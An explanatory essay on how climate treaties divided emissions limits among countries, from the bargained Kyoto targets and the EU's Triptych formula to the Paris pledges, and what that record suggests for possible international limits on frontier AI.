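# Allocation formulas and self-set national pledges: the climate record and international limits on AI

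## Two ways to divide an international limit among countries

An international limit is a ceiling that several countries agree to stay under together, such as a maximum on their greenhouse gas emissions. Governments that want one must decide how much each country may use or must cut, and climate diplomacy offers two main methods. An allocation formula computes each country's share from data such as population, income or past emissions. Under pledge-and-review, each country sets its own commitment and others then assess it, usually in repeated rounds. In textbook accounts, the climate talks moved from formulas, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, to pledges, in the Paris Agreement of 2015, but historians dispute that any formula produced Kyoto's numbers. Governments would face the same choice if they tried to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time.

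### Caps, shares and common rules

A cap limits a total, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide the whole world may emit in a year. It doesn't specify what each country must do, so someone has to divide it among them. A uniform limit needs no division because the same rule binds every party. A common carbon price would work this way, and so would a ceiling on the size of any single AI training run. Some older environmental treaties contain rules of this kind. Bodansky (2011), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, gives the example of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, which has very specific requirements for the construction and design of oil tankers. These requirements apply to each ship, so they don't have to be divided into national shares.

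A uniform rule can still give countries unequal shares. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, originally required its parties to freeze and then halve their production and consumption of CFCs. When every country halves its use, the heaviest users still keep the largest shares. Economists call this grandfathering, which means dividing a limit in proportion to what each party already uses or emits.

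Four families of principle recur in arguments over how much each country should do. Grandfathering bases a country's share on its present use. Its defenders point out that people have built industries and habits around that use, and that abrupt cuts would disrupt them. Many of its critics deny that it is a fairness principle at all. Equal shares per person treats everyone as having the same claim on a common resource, so a country's share follows its population. Responsibility for past use assigns the largest cuts to the countries that have used the most and done the most damage. Ability to pay assigns them to the countries that can best afford them, regardless of who caused the problem. A country's fair share under a stated principle is the effort or allowance that the principle assigns to it.

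An invented example shows how much the choice of principle affects each country's share. Two countries together emit 100 units a year and agree on a cap of 60, so they must cut 40. Country A has 20% of the people, 75% of the income, 60% of present emissions and 90% of past emissions. Country B has the rest. Equal shares and grandfathering divide the 60 units directly. The other two principles concern burdens, so they divide the 40-unit cut. Each country's allowance is then its present emissions minus its share of the cut.

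| Principle | Calculation for A | A's allowance | B's allowance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares per person | 20% of 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Responsibility for past use | 60 − 90% of 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Ability to pay | 60 − 75% of 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Grandfathering | 60% of 60 | 36 | 24 |

A's allowance triples from the top row to the bottom. A formula can also require a country to make larger cuts than it could make at home. If the cap fell to 30, the responsibility rule would require A to cut 63 units when it emits only 60, so A would have to pay for some reductions in B. Real proposals often blend several principles, so countries must also bargain over the weight of each principle and the year from which "past" emissions count.

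All four rules give A and B different obligations because their circumstances differ. Climate negotiators call this differentiation. Pledge-and-review differentiates too, but each country decides which of its circumstances matter.

### From the 1992 convention to Paris

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992, which aimed for developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave each developed country an emissions target for 2008–2012 relative to its 1990 level: 8% below for European Union countries, 6% below for Japan and 8% above for Australia. The protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States and set no targets for developing countries, including China. As a result, the countries willing to take targets produced only about a quarter of world emissions, by Bodansky's figures.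 Governments failed to agree on a new treaty in Copenhagen in 2009. Instead, the leaders of more than 25 countries negotiated the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text that let each party record a target or action it had chosen itself. The full conference agreed only to "take note" of the accord, but a year later the Cancún conference brought the pledges into the UN process, and by early 2011 more than 80 countries had made one. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made self-set pledges the permanent system, and nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

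### Who sets the number, whether it binds, and who checks

Writers on climate policy usually call Kyoto "top-down" and Paris "bottom-up". These labels combine three separate questions: who chooses a country's number, whether the number is legally binding, and who checks that the country has met it. *Climate Contributions and the Paris Agreement* (2016), an article on fairness under the new system, describes the Paris pledges as "voluntary, nationally determined, non-binding", a phrase that covers both who chooses the number and whether it is legally binding.

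The two methods do differ in who chooses each country's target. Countries negotiated their Kyoto targets. Bodansky notes that the United States went into the meeting with a bottom line, in theory, of stabilizing its emissions, but accepted a 7% cut there under international pressure. Under the Copenhagen Accord, countries' targets were simply the pledges they had already announced.

Legal force is a separate matter, as the 1992 convention shows. Article 4.1 legally binds all parties to develop and report on policies of their own design, while the negotiated aim in Article 4.2 of returning emissions to 1990 levels is not binding. C2ES (2014), a brief on the history of the climate effort from a US climate think tank, also treats legal character and differentiation as separate dimensions.

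People disagree about how much legal force matters. Hare, Stockwell and colleagues (2010), in *The architecture of the global climate regime*, argue that the deepest emission cuts are impossible without a legally binding multilateral agreement, because governments need confidence that others will treat their economic interests fairly. Bodansky (2016) grants that a binding commitment may send a stronger signal and give more assurance of compliance, but says it can also lead states to stay out or promise less. In a second 2014 brief, C2ES credited Kyoto's approach with more rigor and comparability, but noted that the countries willing to take on a second round of Kyoto targets accounted for only about 14% of global emissions.

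An outside body can review either a self-set or a negotiated target strictly, or barely examine it. Reviewers need a common standard. Kyoto had detailed international accounting rules for deciding whether a country had complied. The Copenhagen Accord let each developed country choose its own base year and accounting rules, which can make a modest target look like a large one. Hare and colleagues want common accounting rules because without them nobody can compare one country's effort with another's. A government could accept that argument and still prefer to set its own target.

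### How the Paris Agreement works

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets a collective goal of holding global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. It has no rule for dividing that goal into national shares. The parties are to implement the agreement in a way that reflects equity and "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that every country has duties, which differ with its circumstances. Each government decides for itself what this means for its own emissions in tonnes.

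Under the Paris Agreement, each party sets its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. A public registry holds all the NDCs. Each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", an expectation that commentators call the ratchet. Parties may also strengthen a pledge between rounds.

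The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but only some of its provisions are legally binding. Parties "shall" prepare and communicate NDCs and "shall" pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving them, but no article obliges a party to hit its target. Developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide cuts. In the last hours of the Paris talks, US lawyers noticed that the text had "shall" in that sentence, which would have made the cuts a legal duty. The French hosts changed it back to "should", treating the word as a typographical error.

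Review happens country by country and for the world as a whole. Each party regularly submits an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress toward its NDC. Technical experts then examine whether the party is carrying out its pledge and whether its reports follow the guidelines, and identify areas for improvement. Other governments take part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration" of the party's progress. A compliance committee backs up this process and must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

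The collective part is the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of the parties' combined progress toward the agreement's goals. The first took place in 2023, and its outcome was to inform the NDCs due in 2025, though only "in a nationally determined manner". The stocktake can show that the pledges together fall short, and the expert reviews can show that a particular country is behind on its own pledge, but neither procedure is meant to assess whether that country pledged enough. Researchers and courts outside the process have taken up that question, and they usually need a fairness principle to answer it.

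### What a limit on AI could restrict

Carbon dioxide is measured in tonnes, and a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. AI has no such obvious unit, but one candidate is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a chip performs. A ceiling on the compute in any one training run would be a uniform limit. A lower threshold can trigger regulation instead of a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a compute threshold that developers could cross, but above which development would be regulated.

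Governments could also limit the stock of advanced chips that each country holds. Of the candidate limits, this one looks most like an emissions cap, because governments would have to divide a world total and every formula in the table above would have supporters. The closest measure in force is unilateral: the United States restricts which AI chips its companies may sell to China. It has eased some of those controls, for example on Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

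A limit on capabilities would forbid models that can do certain things, such as design their own successors without human control, however little compute they took to train. A limit on deployment would restrict a model's release or use rather than the model itself. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 leaned toward limits on deployment. Its more than 200 signatories wanted international red lines in place by the end of 2026, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported. The campaign endorsed no particular line. Its examples, listed by CoinGeek, include bans on handing nuclear launch authority to AI systems and on the uncontrolled release of agents built for cyberattacks, and nobody would divide such bans into national quotas.

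An international limit could also apply to the speed of AI development. In July 2026, staff from several rival AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that would let the world "pace" development, according to Fortune (2026).

Whatever quantity is limited, someone would have to verify it, and writers disagree on whether that is possible. According to a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, no credible mechanisms exist to verify claims about training runs or model capabilities. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that can be verified and independently audited. Both could be right if the tools are feasible but nobody has put them in place yet.

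As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI exists. In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but did not mention a limit. The US Treasury secretary said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Also in September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at its launch, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The October "Joint Commitment" between the White House and leading AI companies is voluntary (Londono, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026), and no other government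 is a party to it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on whether formulas or pledges work better is indirect, because the same climate talks cannot be run once with each. Negotiating documents record what governments proposed and what they signed, which is often enough to test whether a given formula produced a given target. They are weaker evidence of governments' motives, because delegations write position papers to persuade other delegations.

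A bargaining model starts from assumptions about governments' motives and derives what each government would offer under different rules. It can expose a bad argument, but its conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Many modelers assume that countries will free ride, benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Bodansky points out that the European Union went ahead with its emissions trading scheme while the United States and China had no national targets, which fits that assumption poorly.

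Laboratory experiments come closest to a clean comparison because the experimenter can randomly assign groups to different rules and hold everything else fixed. But the players are typically individuals who have small sums at stake and do not answer to voters.

Emissions data come from actual countries, but it is hard to tell whether a treaty caused the changes they show. A recession lowers emissions under any treaty, and the governments that accept a demanding target may be the ones that already expected to meet it.

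Fair-share calculations can measure how far a pledge falls short once someone has chosen a principle of fairness, but they do not determine which principle to use. In countries where judges have the power to bind the government, court rulings show whether a fairness argument can do so domestically, but they are poor evidence of what the same government would concede in a negotiation.

There is little evidence on AI itself. Companies and governments have made promises over the past few years, and anyone can compare the ones that were specific enough to check with what happened later. Researchers and campaigners have also drafted treaties, which are good evidence of what the drafters think is workable but much weaker evidence of what the United States or China would sign.

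## How the Kyoto Protocol's national targets were set

No formula produced the Kyoto Protocol's national targets, as anyone can check in the public proposals and drafts. Governments proposed several formulas between 1995 and 1997, some precise enough to compute a cut for every developed country, but they never agreed on one. They settled the numbers by bargaining in the last days of the conference, and delegates carried their final figures up to the podium.

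### Equal percentages or different ones

The negotiations began in 1995 in Berlin, where governments decided that developed countries would take on numerical targets and developing countries would accept no new commitments. The developed group included the rich industrial countries and formerly communist states such as Russia and Ukraine. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, an Argentine diplomat, chaired the talks.

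The parties disagreed early on about whether every developed country should cut its emissions by the same percentage. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an eyewitness history for the UN climate secretariat, lists the European Union, the United States and the main bloc of developing countries among those that at first wanted a uniform percentage. Australia, Iceland, Japan, Norway and Switzerland wanted targets that differed by country.

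A flat percentage cut is a form of grandfathering. Brazil objected that it penalized countries whose emissions were already low, because each further tonne costs them more to avoid. Some supporters of the flat rate backed it because they feared that bargaining over different obligations would never end, not because they thought it was the fairest rule.

### The formulas that governments proposed

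*Burden Differentiation* (Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal, 2000) catalogued 17 schemes for dividing emissions cuts unequally among countries, most of them proposed by governments in the talks. Many only listed factors to consider. Iran, for example, listed eight criteria, including the size of a country's defense budget, but did not say how much that should count. Norway, France, Japan and Brazil proposed formulas that negotiators could use to calculate targets.

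Norway's formula is a weighted index. A compilation of proposals from the UNFCCC (1997) gives it as:

Yi = A[x(Bi/B) + y(Ci/C) + z(Di/D)]

- Yi is the percentage cut for country i, which Norway wanted to measure against the emissions projected for a specified year.
- Bi is the country's emissions per unit of GDP, a measure of how efficiently its economy uses fossil fuels.
- Ci is its GDP per person, a measure of wealth.
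- Di is its emissions per person.
- B, C and D are the averages of the same three quantities for all the developed countries.
- x, y and z are weights that add up to 1.
- A is a scale factor, which negotiators would adjust until the national cuts added up to the total they wanted.

A country that is average on every indicator has ratios of 1 and cuts by A percent. Being above average on an indicator raises a country's cut by an amount that depends on that indicator's weight. Suppose A is 5, and take two invented countries. The first is rich and efficient, with GDP per person 25% above average, emissions per unit of GDP 20% below, and average emissions per person. The second is poorer and less efficient, with GDP per person 40% below average, emissions per unit of GDP 50% above, and emissions per person 10% below. If emissions per unit of GDP get half the weight and the other two indicators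 a quarter each, the rich country must cut 4.8% and the poorer one 5.6%. If GDP per person gets half the weight instead, the rich country must cut 5.4% and the poorer one 4.5%.

Norway proposed no numbers for the weights but recommended that emissions per unit of GDP count most, arguing that this would lower the total cost. The choice also suited Norway, which is rich and gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower. Iceland, which has one of the world's highest shares of renewable energy, proposed almost the same formula with a fourth term that gave smaller cuts to countries with a high share.

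France proposed that countries' emissions per person converge by 2100 on a level between 1.6 and 2.2 tonnes of carbon. As Ringius and colleagues write the rule, a country's 2010 target is its emissions per person in 2000 raised to the power 9/10, multiplied by the 2100 goal raised to the power 1/10. With a goal of 1.9 tonnes, a country at 6 tonnes per person would have to cut to about 5.3 by 2010, or by 11%. A country at 3 tonnes would have to cut by less than 5%. France, with its nuclear power stations, had low emissions per person for a rich country. It withdrew the proposal after the EU agreed on a common position.

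Japan made two proposals, and both let countries choose the measure that suited them. The first, in December 1996, offered a choice between a ceiling on emissions per person and a percentage cut from 1990 levels, without specifying either number. The second, in October 1997, set a base cut of 5% from 1990 levels. A country whose emissions per unit of GDP were below the developed-country average could scale down its cut in proportion, so a country at half the average would cut only 2.5%. Countries with low emissions per person could do the same using that measure, and Japan wanted a similar concession for countries with fast-growing populations. Because no country would have to cut more than 5% and many would cut less, the group's total cut would be below 5%. Within days, The Japan Times' *Japan's CO2 cuts would keep gas at 1990 level at best* (1997) reported that critics in Japan and abroad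 called the formula too lenient and full of loopholes.

Brazil's proposal, which the secretariat circulated in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997), was the most radical. It called for developed countries to cut their combined emissions 30% by 2020 and divide the effort according to how much each had contributed to global warming. A simple climate model would estimate each country's contribution by converting its emissions into a rise in temperature. Using contributions to warming instead of annual emissions makes a large difference because greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades or longer. Brazil projected that developing countries' annual emissions would match those of developed countries by 2037, but that their contribution to warming would not do so until 2162. A developed country that exceeded its ceiling would pay $3.33 per unit of excess into a "clean development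 fund" for projects in developing countries. Brazil would have owed nothing and could have drawn on the fund.

The Kyoto conference sent Brazil's proposal to the convention's scientific advisory body for study. Kyoto's clean development mechanism had superseded the proposed fund, according to UNFCCC's *Scientific and Methodological Aspects of the Proposal by Brazil* (1998). The mechanism gives developed countries credit for projects that reduce emissions in developing countries. Dutch researchers later found a technical error in Brazil's method that overstated the developed countries' contribution.

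Governments agreed to a fair extent on principles. Ringius and colleagues count at least ten schemes that made the polluter pay and at least eight that asked more of countries with more capacity. But governments translated the same principle into different indicators, and their choices seemed to reflect their national interests. Japan favored emissions per person and per unit of GDP. Russia, whose vast territory would lower its score, joined Poland in proposing emissions per unit of territory.

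At the mid-1997 session, the supporters of a uniform cut merged their proposals into a single text. The supporters of differentiation could not merge theirs, so the secretariat printed their formulas one after another. Estrada privately told colleagues at the session that the only differentiation he could envisage was to let countries negotiate their own targets. Switzerland was still trying to broker a common list of criteria during the Kyoto conference, but the list came out unchanged.

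### The last days at Kyoto

The conference opened on December 1, 1997, and the parties hardly discussed the size of individual targets until its final days. On December 8, Estrada gave developed countries until three o'clock the next afternoon to send him numbers, and warned that otherwise he would produce his own text. He had already drafted a list with the secretariat, and ministers saw it informally over lunch that day. The same day, US Vice President Al Gore publicly told American negotiators to show flexibility.

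No official submission arrived by the deadline, so Estrada put his own figures into the draft. Depledge says Estrada based them on the targets countries had already offered, what he had heard of their latest positions, and his wish for the strongest result he could get. The EU's 8% was roughly halfway between its own proposal of 15% and the American proposal of zero.

| Party | Proposed before or early in the conference | Estrada's list, December 9 | Final target |
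| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −5%, with lower rates for some | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | −3% | −5% | −6% |
| Russia | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| New Zealand | −5% | 0% | 0% |
| Norway | no number | +5% | +1% |
| Australia | no number | +5% | +8% |
| Iceland | no number | +10% | +10% |

All figures are changes from 1990. The columns aren't strictly comparable because the EU, Japan and New Zealand made their offers for three greenhouse gases, while the final targets cover six.

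Within two hours of the list's release, Estrada had suspended the meeting and delegations were coming to him about their numbers. In his next draft he left the column for targets blank. Near the end of the final session he invited the developed countries to bring their figures to the podium, and the secretariat typed them in as they came. The meeting adopted the list without debate, although Iceland said its target was unattainable. Estrada had hoped for a combined cut of 6% after hearing that the United States might go beyond 5%, but Russia and Ukraine then insisted on targets of zero, and the total came to 5.2%.

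Large countries outside the EU that disliked their figure on Estrada's list changed it. Only nine parties ended up with a different figure, but they included the United States, Russia, Japan, Ukraine and Canada, some of the largest emitters in the group. The small number of changes can overstate the chairman's role in setting the targets, because the EU and its 15 members all shared one of the unchanged figures.

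### How closely the formulas match the result

One of the formulas that governments proposed but did not adopt might have produced targets close to those agreed at Kyoto. In *An Evaluation of Pre-Kyoto Differentiation Proposals for National Greenhouse Gas Abatement Targets*, Torvanger and Godal (2004) calculated national targets under three of the governments' proposals and three general fairness principles, and ranked them by their resemblance to the Kyoto targets. Japan's second proposal came closest, followed by the French and then the Norwegian. Grandfathering, which they call the sovereignty principle, came next, then ability to pay. The egalitarian rule of equal shares per person came last, and they describe it as particularly infeasible.

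Torvanger and Godal measure political feasibility by resemblance to the Kyoto targets. This is a rough measure because it treats one outcome as the standard for everything governments might have accepted. A different chairman or another day of talks could have produced other numbers that the same delegations would have signed. Signing also did not guarantee that a target was feasible, since the United States agreed to its 7% target and never ratified the protocol. Kyoto's targets applied only to developed countries, so a close match to them does not show what China or India would have agreed to.

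Even the top-ranked formula does not match several of the targets. As Japan proposed it, the formula allowed only cuts of between zero and 5%, but the EU, the United States, Japan and Canada all accepted larger cuts, and Australia, Norway and Iceland received increases. The last-place ranking of equal shares per person is more robust, because that formula would have required enormous cuts from the United States within about 15 years, and no plausible variation in the Kyoto bargaining would have produced them.

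### Whether Kyoto was "top-down"

Two decades later, Depledge (2022) returned to the subject in *The “top-down” Kyoto Protocol?*, irritated that so many articles called the Protocol "top-down" in passing without defining the term. She argues that the label has spread a false belief that the targets were imposed on governments. She attributes this belief, which she calls a caricature, partly to confusion between the process that produced the targets and their substance, and partly to a wish to make the Paris Agreement look newer and better by contrast. She would drop the top-down and bottom-up metaphor altogether.

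The negotiating record supports her on the central point. Her earlier history had described the method as "de facto" a form of pledging, with each country adopting the target it could agree to. She is not a detached witness, since she was there and Estrada reviewed that history before publication. But others independently concluded that the targets did not come from a formula. Ybema, Jansen and Ormel (2000), in *Project Definition and Introduction to Some Key Concepts and Issues*, wrote that Kyoto's differentiation "was not founded on a specific method". They were trying to design a formula for the next round, and had no obvious reason to deny that Kyoto had used one. Russia's target is perhaps the clearest case of a country choosing for itself. Its emissions had already fallen far below the 1990 level as its economy shrank, so a target of no change from 1990 required no cuts.

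The EU, the United States and Japan probably took one another's positions into account when they set their Kyoto targets. The EU had told the conference that it would accept differentiation only if it did not have to do more than the other major players, and Estrada had promised that the big economies would have comparable rates. The United States arrived offering zero and left with 7%, between the EU's 8% and Japan's 6%. Governments choosing in isolation would be unlikely to end up with targets this close together. Some later writers understate this influence, including in *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance*, which calls the targets "unilaterally determined" because developed countries wrote them down in the final hours and handed them in without further multilateral discussion. That fairly describes the last session but leaves out the negotiations in the days before.

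The better defense of the old label is how the targets were treated after they were set. Once a target was in the treaty's annex, a country could not revise it alone. The targets were legally binding, and they shared a five-year commitment period and a common method for converting six gases into one unit. These rules allowed countries to trade emission credits. *Climate Change and the Law* (Wold, Hunter and Powers, 2013) describes clear targets that countries could meet in part through such trading, which would make little sense if each country counted its tonnes differently. Governments bargained over the accounting as well. They could choose 1995 instead of 1990 as the base year for three industrial gases, a concession mainly to Japan, and former communist countries also had some freedom over their base year. Even so, the rules for a Paris pledge are much looser.

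Depledge's opponents can therefore still claim that Kyoto bound countries more tightly than Paris does, but not that a formula or an outside authority chose the targets. The targets were pledges that governments negotiated. Each government could refuse a number it disliked, and what it was willing to offer depended on what the others offered.

### The formula inside the European Union

The EU did use a formula to share out its own target. Kyoto's annex lists every member state at −8%, but the EU had always said it would redistribute the total internally. Other countries resented this because the EU was opposing differentiated targets for everyone else. When the EU announced in March 1997 that its members' shares would run from a 30% cut for Luxembourg to a 40% increase for Portugal, Australia responded by proposing the same range of targets for developed countries.

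Researchers at the University of Utrecht designed the method, known as the Triptych approach, at the request of the Dutch government, which held the EU presidency in early 1997. It divides each country's carbon dioxide emissions into three parts and applies a different rule to each.

For electricity, the method assumed that consumption across the EU would grow by 1% a year instead of the expected 1.5%, but allowed somewhat faster growth in Greece, Spain, Portugal and Ireland. It then required minimum shares of renewable energy and of plants that produce both heat and power, and limited the use of coal and oil. Each country could keep as much nuclear power as it wanted, and natural gas would supply the rest. For heavy industry that competes internationally, such as steel and chemicals, the method assumed the same growth in production and the same improvement in energy efficiency for every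 country.

The third part covered homes, services, transport, farming and light industry. Emissions per person in these sectors would converge on a common level by a date such as 2030, with an adjustment for climate. If a country started at 3 tonnes per person in 1990 and the common level for 2030 was 2 tonnes, its allowance for 2010 would be 2.5 tonnes per person. The country's overall allowance was the sum of the three parts, and it could meet that total however it liked. The Triptych calculation produces a collective figure by adding up the national allowances, whereas Norway's formula needs a collective target before it can produce national ones.

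Ministers treated these results as a starting point. The final targets, agreed in June 1998, ranged from −28% for Luxembourg to +27% for Portugal. The EU's overall target had by then fallen from a 15% cut to 8%, yet Portugal's permitted increase had shrunk by 13 points and Luxembourg's required cut by only two. Rescaling the earlier shares proportionally would not produce that result, so at least some of the change came from political bargaining or new inputs.

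Ybema and colleagues say that the Triptych study did a lot to help the EU agree. They may have been inclined to think well of a formula because they wanted to develop their own, but there are good reasons to expect a formula to work better inside the EU than at Kyoto. Only 15 governments had to agree, and they already made law together, with a court to enforce it. They were also fairly similar in their economies, past emissions and costs of cutting emissions, according to Ringius and colleagues, who conclude that it is hard to predict how well the method would suit a more varied group.

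The EU also had ways to compensate members who would otherwise object. The four countries given a larger allowance for electricity were the poorest members and already received money from the EU's Cohesion Fund. A government that disliked its climate target had a reason to compromise, because it could expect to need its partners' votes on the budget or farming soon. The countries at Kyoto had no common budget and few such ties.

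A formula can still be useful when nobody intends to follow it exactly. Jansen, Battjes and colleagues (2001) argue in *Sharing the Burden of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* that sharing rules give negotiations a structure and show what different agreements would mean in tonnes of emissions, while politicians still make the final decision. The EU used Triptych in roughly this way. At the 1997 talks, however, the EU argued against attempting differentiated targets for all developed countries, citing the great difficulty of reaching agreement among its own 15 members.

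## Why governments turned to self-set pledges between 2001 and 2015

Governments built the Paris Agreement on self-set pledges, but the idea was older. Japan proposed pledge-and-review in 1991, with support from Britain and France, during the talks on the UN climate convention. Environmental groups mocked it as "hedge and retreat", and in 1995 governments chose to negotiate binding targets instead. They had reversed that choice by 2015, mostly because the US Senate would not accept binding targets that left out China, and China would not accept binding targets at all. Other causes contributed, but the evidence for them is weaker.

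### The US Senate's condition

A US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. In July 1997, four months before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on what kind of climate agreement the country should sign (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). In the resolution, usually called Byrd-Hagel after two of its sponsors, they opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. They also opposed new limits on developed countries unless the same agreement contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period (U.S. Senate, *S. Res. 98*, 1997).

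Under this condition, a commitment from China to "limit" its emissions would have been enough, even without cuts. The senators didn't object to negotiated targets or formulas. A formula that gave China a generous ceiling could have met the condition on developing countries, if China had agreed to it.

Bill Clinton's administration accepted the Kyoto Protocol anyway, with no targets for developing countries. It then declined to submit it to the Senate until those countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. In 2001 George W. Bush rejected the protocol. In a letter quoted in Milkoreit (2019), *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, he objected that Kyoto "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. His objections match the two conditions in the resolution.

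The evidence for this cause is strong. Senators wrote down their condition before Kyoto, and presidents of both parties then behaved as if it mattered, although the resolution had no legal force. Twelve years later, the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* still used it as the test for any new deal. It is less clear what the Senate would have approved. Senators never voted on a treaty with targets for China, and Bodansky doubted in 2011 that they would consent even to such a treaty.

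### China, India and binding caps

China overtook the United States as the world's largest emitter in 2006. By Milkoreit's figures, the United States' share of world emissions fell from 23% in 1997 to 13% by 2015, when China's share was about 25%. A treaty that limited only developed countries therefore covered a shrinking share of world emissions.

The large developing countries wanted developed countries to accept a second round of Kyoto targets but would not take any themselves. Bodansky concluded that they preferred no deal to one with internationally defined limits on their emissions, even if every other major emitter accepted limits too. Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, attributes this to a fear that limits would stifle their economic growth. The developing countries also had a fairness argument, because developed countries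 had produced most past emissions and had promised in 1992 to take the lead.

A government can support a fairness principle and still refuse a cap based on it. In 2007 India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that his country's emissions per person would never exceed the average of the developed countries. India's government liked the principle of equal shares per person, which would have given the country a ceiling far above what it was emitting, but it did not want a treaty to turn that principle into a binding number.

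The US Senate would not accept a Kyoto-style treaty with binding targets for developed countries alone, and China and India would not accept one with binding targets for everyone. That left an agreement in which all countries had similar legal duties but none was legally required to meet an emissions target. Governments still had to settle who would choose the targets, because they could have negotiated non-binding ones, as they did in 1992.

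Bodansky argues that many governments resisted internationally negotiated targets because they see climate change mainly as a domestic matter. It affects energy, farming, industry, transport and land use. Building a coalition at home for any policy is hard enough, and a target negotiated abroad makes it harder. Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator at Copenhagen, made a similar point at the time when, as Milkoreit quotes him, he wanted "our international and domestic postures in sync", unlike at Kyoto. This was a reason to let each country pledge what its own politics could deliver, whatever the pledge's legal status.

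### Why Japan, Russia and Canada refused new targets

Kyoto's targets ran out in 2012. Canada withdrew from the protocol, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take targets for a second period. According to Milkoreit, these governments often justified their decisions by pointing out that Kyoto covered too little of the world's emissions without the United States and China.

Governments have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to admitting failure, and Canada was far over its target. Falkner argues that countries that had struggled or failed to comply were reluctant to accept rigid targets again. This fits Canada but not Russia, which had met its target without trying. Russia's refusal is better evidence that low coverage mattered, or that its government saw little to gain.

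Most of these refusals became final only after 2009, so they cannot explain why leaders wrote the Copenhagen Accord that year. They did close off the alternative of continuing with negotiated binding targets, because by 2012 few governments outside the EU would have joined such an effort.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

In 2005 the Kyoto parties began negotiating new targets for developed countries. The United States was not a party, so in Bali in 2007 governments opened a second set of talks under the 1992 convention, covering all countries. Both sets of talks were supposed to finish in Copenhagen in December 2009.

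Before the Copenhagen conference, the United States proposed an "implementing agreement" under the convention that would let countries carry out their commitments in line with domestic law. Countries announced their targets before the conference too, including China, which offered to reduce its emissions per unit of GDP. When the formal talks stalled, Barack Obama worked out the core of the Copenhagen Accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

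UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so objections from a handful of countries led by Sudan, Venezuela and Bolivia stopped the conference from adopting the accord. Milkoreit describes a wider anger among delegates, many of whom thought the accord inequitable because it put the same kind of obligation on every country, and doubted that voluntary promises would work. They also resented that a few leaders had written the text behind closed doors after midnight. After Kyoto, they had little reason to believe an American promise.

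A year later in Cancún, governments expanded the accord from three pages to thirty and adopted it. Only Bolivia objected this time, and the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, noted its objection and proceeded with the adoption. Countries with pledges now accounted for roughly 80% of world emissions. The decision explicitly left open the form of the long-term system, so governments that still wanted binding targets could treat the pledges as a stopgap.

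### From Durban to Paris

Governments returned to the long-term question in Durban in 2011. The African Group (2013), the negotiating bloc of African countries, summarized the resulting mandate as completing, by 2015, a protocol, another legal instrument or "an agreed outcome with legal force" that would take effect by 2020. The new agreement would apply to all countries, as the EU had pushed for. In return, the EU accepted a second round of Kyoto targets. The mandate did not settle who would choose each country's target.

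In Warsaw in 2013, governments invited every country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution" and submit it well before the Paris conference. The word "contribution" was a concession, as some governments wanted "commitments" and others "actions" or "plans". Negotiators at times wrote "####" in place of the disputed word, according to *The Paradox of Pledging*, an article from the Canadian think tank IISD. Developing countries argued that "contribution" better suited their needs and their smaller historical responsibility.

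In November 2014 the United States and China announced their emissions targets together. China said its emissions would stop growing around 2030. Milkoreit argues that this determined the form of the Paris Agreement, because an agreement that contradicted the shared position of the two largest emitters was hardly conceivable. In December 2014, in Lima, governments agreed on what information countries should supply with their pledges. Falkner counts about 160 pledges submitted before the Paris talks, so anyone who wanted an allocation formula at Paris would have had to renegotiate targets that most governments had already published.

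The Paris Agreement's legal wording then had to be acceptable to the United States. A president can join some international agreements without a Senate vote if their obligations are procedural, repeat duties the Senate has already approved, or match existing US law. Duties to submit a pledge and report on it could qualify, since the Senate had approved reporting duties in the 1992 convention, but a duty to meet a new emissions target probably could not. Brookings' *An America not in Paris* attributes the non-binding structure largely to Obama's need to avoid the Senate, and the late change from "shall" to "should" supports that reading. The EU had wanted binding targets but gave them up.

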